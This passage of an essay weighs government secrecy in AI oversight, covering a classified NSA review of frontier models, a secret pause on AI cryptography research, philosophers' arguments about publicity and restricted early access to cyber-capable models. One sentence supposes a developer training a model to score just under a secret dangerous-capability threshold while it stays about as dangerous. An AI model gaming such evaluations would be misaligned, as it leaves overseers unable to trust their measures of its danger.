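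VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to stop, but he could not establish whether all three did. A Reuters report, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed people who say that all three did. One said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The public learned of the NSA's request in December, the same week that the agency announced weaknesses in encryption.

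The NSA has also shown the companies proposed rules. People doing sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry would need security clearances, and the agency would see any significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

### Lazar on power that citizens can't see

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, the philosopher Seth Lazar gives a rights-based argument against government power that nobody can check. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's lives when they can't do the same to you. He argues that using power for good ends is usually not enough to justify it. Officials must also follow proper procedures (legitimacy) and have a right to the power in the first place (authority). Both depend on what he calls the publicity requirement, which is that reasonably competent citizens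 must be able to determine that officials are using power properly.

Legitimacy depends on publicity because proper procedures include holding officials to account, and citizens can't do this if they can't tell whether officials broke the rules. Lazar adds that limits on officials help to make citizens their equals, because officials have power over citizens but citizens set the terms for its use. He argues that someone who can't tell whether she is being treated as an equal is not being treated as one. This last step is debatable, since a patient under anaesthetic can't tell how the surgeon is treating her. But the patient could find out afterwards, and a permanent secret would prevent citizens from doing so.

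On authority, Lazar compares authorising officials to giving consent. Consent counts for little if you don't know what you are agreeing to, and you can't withdraw it from an arrangement you've never heard of. He imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables through a secret random draw and keeps no record of who was chosen. A constable who orders you to pick up a wrapper can't show that anyone appointed him, and Lazar doubts that you have any more reason to obey him than to obey a stranger.

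The NSA's position is less absurd than the constable's because everyone knows the NSA is a real agency. But a developer asked to stop a line of research could still want to know which law lets the agency ask, and what happens if the developer refuses. If the answer is in an unpublished framework, voters can't look it up, even if the developer can.

Lazar's duty to explain is owed mainly to the political community. Vredenburgh's right to an explanation belongs to people subject to a decision, such as CK, and Lazar regards his argument as complementary to hers. If the NSA gave OpenAI full reasons for holding back a model, it might meet its duty to OpenAI and still leave voters unable to tell whether it had acted properly. Someone waiting for that model has the same claim to know why it's late as every other citizen, including those who never use AI, and can't waive that claim for them.

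Lazar thinks the community usually needs an account of the system for making decisions more than an explanation of each decision, as long as officials could explain a particular one if asked. The NSA could therefore meet his standard without publishing a report on every model.

Lazar allows several exceptions. Some decisions are entirely a person's own to make, such as whom to befriend, but this exception hardly applies to a government agency. An extremely important goal can sometimes justify power that is neither legitimate nor properly authorised. He also accepts unexplained medical AI, because trials can show whether it works, patients have good reasons to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. The public has less reason to trust the NSA in this way, because there are no published results to check and the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them.

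The exception that best suits the NSA is for systems that would stop working if everyone understood them. Lazar's example is a military that uses AI against its enemies. It shouldn't explain its methods to those enemies, but it should explain them in a secure setting to representatives of the people it protects. He insists that the demand for an explanation is no weaker in such a case, though the audience is different.

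The June order doesn't require anyone to report to Congress on the review, although Congress's intelligence committees oversee the NSA and could ask about it. If their members have seen the threshold and a list of the models held back, Lazar's requirement may be largely met. But voters need to know at least whether the committees have seen these things, because otherwise they can't tell if anyone is checking on their behalf.

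Lazar's argument gives people outside the United States little basis for complaint. A software company in Nairobi may wait just as long for a model as one in Ohio, but Kenyans never authorised the NSA to do anything and can't vote its overseers out. Any complaint they have must rest on something else, such as a right not to be put at risk by a foreign government's secrets.

### A public rule for keeping secrets

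The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in his 1999 article "Democratic Secrecy" that democracy needs publicity, but that some policies citizens have good reason to want can't work if they are made public. Officials can reduce this conflict by keeping a secret only for a while or by revealing part of it. Thompson held that any decision to keep a secret should itself be open to public debate. This is second-order publicity, or openness about what kinds of things officials keep secret, who decides and under what rules.

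Unmarked police cars pass the test because drivers know that the police use them and can campaign against the practice, even though they don't know which cars they are. California's confidential reports on AI risk also pass, because anyone can read in SB 53 what they cover and who receives them.

The legal scholar David Pozen draws a related distinction between shallow and deep secrets. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that officials are withholding something and can roughly guess what, and deep if they don't know it exists. The NSA's hacking test is a shallow secret, since the White House announced in June that it would be classified. The request to pause research was a deep secret for weeks.

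The table compares what a public rule would settle with what the public knows about the review.

| What a public rule would settle | What the public knows |
|---|---|
| What officials may keep secret | The hacking test is classified, but so far the White House has withheld the whole framework |
| Who decides | The NSA's director decides which models are covered; it isn't clear who can have one held back |
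| The criteria | Hacking ability, but not the threshold |
| What reviewers can do to a model | The order authorises no licensing, while Axios reports that the administration has rejected some models |
| Who checks the reviewers | The order names no independent checker and requires no report to Congress |
| When the secrecy ends | Early access lasts up to 30 days, but no date is set for publishing anything |

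The review mostly falls short on second-order publicity. The June order specifies who designates a model, so a citizen can object to giving that job to a spy agency, but she can't object to a power to reject models if she has never heard of it.

Officials could fill several of these gaps without much risk. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that nothing justifies hiding relatively safe information such as the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria. The argument seems right for the definition and the kinds of ability the NSA tests. It is more doubtful for the exact threshold, because a developer who knew the limit was 80 could train a model to score 79 without making it much less dangerous.

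The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the standard, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres already work in secure facilities, so they could find mistakes in the test without revealing it. But their staff would also work in secret, so voters would still have to trust their findings, although they could judge the published criteria for themselves.

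The pause is a harder case. If the NSA had announced in October that it wanted companies to stop their cryptographic research, everyone would have guessed that researchers had found something. The NSA could argue that it needed time to prepare advice first, which is a decent reason to keep that particular request secret for a few weeks. But the government could have published a general rule about such requests in June. The rule might have allowed the NSA to ask a developer to suspend research for 60 days, and required it to inform the intelligence committees within a week and disclose the request within a year. It wouldn't have mentioned cryptography or revealed where an attacker should look.

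The NSA could also publish the number of requests it makes. American companies already report how many national security letters, the FBI's secret demands for customer records, they receive, in broad bands such as 0 to 499. But there are perhaps a dozen leading models a year, so the public would learn nothing from such a band. An exact figure could give away a particular case, so it would be better to publish it after a delay. The US Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years, but for AI models one year may be enough, since newer models will have overtaken most of those under review by then.

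### Bentham's publicity and Sidgwick's secrets

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, supported publicity entirely for its results. In an essay on how legislatures should work, written around 1791, he argued that publicity makes members do their duty, gives people reason to trust them and lets the assembly benefit from what outsiders know. He called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy". To critics who said the public was too ignorant to judge, he replied that people would judge anyway, and would judge worse without the facts. Events in the first week of December 2026 fit his reply fairly well. According to Geo News, the government's vague warning about encryption triggered a dramatic fall in the price of bitcoin, as investors judged with very little information.

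Bentham allowed exceptions where publicity would help an enemy, hurt innocent people unnecessarily or punish guilty ones too severely. The first exception covers the NSA's test questions, and probably its pause request while the agency was preparing its advice. It doesn't seem to cover the definition of a trusted partner. The second might protect a company whose share price would collapse if investors heard that the government had rejected its model, but it would not justify hiding the government's power to reject models.

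Bentham valued outsiders' knowledge, which is also relevant to the pause. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort is doomed because foreign companies will do the research that Americans can't. A Reuters source said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If so, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. The NSA may have a good answer, perhaps that China could have stolen the results from the labs, which VandeHei reports is a worry among intelligence officials. But because the request was secret, independent experts couldn't raise the problem in October, when it would have been easiest to fix.

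Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, allowed much more secrecy than Bentham's exceptions did. In *The Methods of Ethics* he argued that it may be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly, because open action sets an example or destroys trust. He saw that this opinion would do harm if everybody held it, and concluded that it should itself be "kept comparatively secret". This view, which philosophers call esoteric morality, is the opposite of second-order publicity because it recommends hiding the rule as well as the act.

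Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in a 2010 article, "Secrecy in Consequentialism". They argue that consequentialists can't avoid his conclusion. If an act's rightness depends on its results, and its results depend on who finds out, then secrecy can sometimes determine whether the act is right. The usual example is a surgeon who could kill one patient and use his organs to save four others. If people knew that surgeons did this, they would stay away from hospitals and many more would die, but this objection doesn't apply if nobody ever finds out. Lazari-Radek and Singer think that esoteric morality helps explain our horror at such cases. We have good reason to want people to disapprove strongly of surgeons who kill, so our disapproval is poor evidence that the act would be wrong in a case where it did more good.

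Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of British colonial governors. He objected to the idea of an elite acting on a theory it hides from the people it governs. Defenders can rightly answer that anyone, including a nurse, may end up with a justified secret, but an agency that secretly reviews the world's most capable AI models resembles a colonial governor much more than a nurse.

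Even a committed consequentialist should doubt that hiding the rules of the review produces better results. Imagine that it saves $20 million a year because companies speak more freely, and that if the rules leak, the loss of trust costs $300 million. If 200 people know the rules, and each has a 0.2 percent chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is

1 − 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

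or about a third. The expected loss is about $100 million, five times the gain. On these figures, hiding the rules makes sense only if no more than 34 people know them. A review that involves several companies and half a dozen agencies needs many more than that.

Esoteric morality also makes official assurances less credible. An official who says that the government has no other secret rules for AI would say the same if she followed Sidgwick and thought it best to hide them. Citizens who know that officials may reason this way have no reason to believe her. A consequentialist has to count this loss of trust as a harm, but the harm disappears if nobody suspects that officials think like Sidgwick.

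So the two grounds still diverge when a secret is perfectly kept. If a hidden review works well, never leaks and causes no suspicion, Sidgwick would see nothing wrong with it. But Lazar finds it almost true by definition that a state whose citizens could never check its power would lack legitimacy and authority, however good its decisions were. VandeHei ends his report by calling the government's handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking". He may be right about the results, but a citizen who agreed could still say that she should have been able to find out about it before he did.

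OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role on other grounds. He said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that it gets to determine how companies do such sensitive work and "who sees what when". Lazar could agree that this decision belongs to a government and not to OpenAI. But a government's authority comes from its citizens, which is a reason to tell them how it decides.

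### Early access for selected users

Companies also decide who gets access to which models, and when. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, only to selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix their software before criminals had similar tools. By November it was releasing one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards and is on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only by application to organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in which people who verify their identity can use its models for security work that the ordinary versions refuse. It reserves the most permissive versions for a smaller group.

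The case for restricting access to such a model is mostly consequentialist. A company should give it to a security team at Microsoft, which can do a lot of good with it, and keep it from criminal hackers, who can do a lot of harm. Neither has a right to it, because wanting to use a model, like wanting its weights, doesn't usually entitle someone to it.

People without access may still have a claim to protection, and whether selective access respects that claim depends on what the chosen organisations do. If the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw in software that millions of computers use, a clinic in Leeds benefits as soon as it installs the update. If a large bank uses the model only to find flaws in its own systems, the clinic gets nothing, and criminals may turn from the bank to easier targets. Fixes can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw,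 which leaves the clinic worse off until it updates. A company that wanted to justify to the clinic why others got early access could require those organisations to work on shared software first.

Both companies do better than the White House on second-order publicity, because anyone can learn that their restricted versions exist, what they are for and roughly who can apply. The government will also give "trusted partners" early access to covered models, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that the criteria are not public. A power company that doesn't get access can't tell whether it failed to qualify or wasn't considered, and it might suspect that competitors were chosen for their political connections. That suspicion may be unfair, but publishing the criteria would be an easy way to dispel it.

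It's less clear how much of this private companies owe the public. Lazar distinguishes companies that merely operate with the community's permission from those that do a public authority's work on its behalf, and holds the second kind to much the same standards as a government. A developer that decides which banks can have a powerful hacking tool seems to be moving towards the second kind. Its role is similar to issuing firearms licences, where applicants can normally read the rules and appeal.

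### Chemical plants and the reading rooms

In 1999 the United States faced a similar choice about information on chemical plants. A 1990 law required about 15,000 plants and other sites to calculate what would happen in a serious accident, including how far a cloud of poisonous gas could travel and how many people lived within that distance. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) planned to put the results online. Security officials warned that terrorists could search them for the plants where an attack would kill the most people.

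Congress responded with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which exempted the scenarios from freedom of information requests for at least a year. The act also required the government to assess how much publishing them on the internet would help terrorists and how far public disclosure would push companies to prevent accidents, which are essentially the two sides of the consequentialist test. The government published both assessments in 2000, then adopted a rule that let the public read the scenarios on paper in about 50 supervised reading rooms, with at least one in each state.

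A woman living near a refinery could go to a reading room, show photo identification and read the scenarios for every plant in her area, taking notes but not copies. The Act also required most companies to hold a public meeting about their risks, and people could ask the EPA whether a particular address lay in a zone that an accident could reach. She could therefore learn whether she was in danger, then question the company or decide to move. But reading the details may have meant taking a day off work and driving 200 miles, so the right was less useful to many residents than it appeared.

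Anyone could also read scenarios for plants elsewhere, but only ten a month. At that rate, a campaigner would need 125 years to compare all 15,000. This limit was the main protection against terrorists, because the main danger came from a complete list, and it had little effect on residents, who rarely need more than a few entries. But it also prevented much of what consequentialists value in disclosure, such as rankings that shame the owners of the most dangerous plants into using safer chemicals. The Act gave qualified researchers separate access, but they could not pass the scenarios on.

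The reading rooms served the rights-based ground better than the consequentialist one, because they gave each resident the information she could most plausibly claim but made it harder to use for everyone's benefit. Few AI secrets can be divided up this way. A refinery accident mainly threatens the refinery's neighbours, whereas a model that can break into water systems threatens people everywhere, so no group of residents has a stronger claim than the rest. A visitor to a reading room could also memorise the idea behind an attack on encryption, but not 15,000 accident scenarios.

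The government's method of restricting the information would be easier to copy. Congress passed a public law, officials published their estimates of the harm and the benefit, and the final rule set who could read what, where and how often. A resident who thought the limit of ten plants a month was too low knew which rule to complain about and could ask her representative in Congress to change it.
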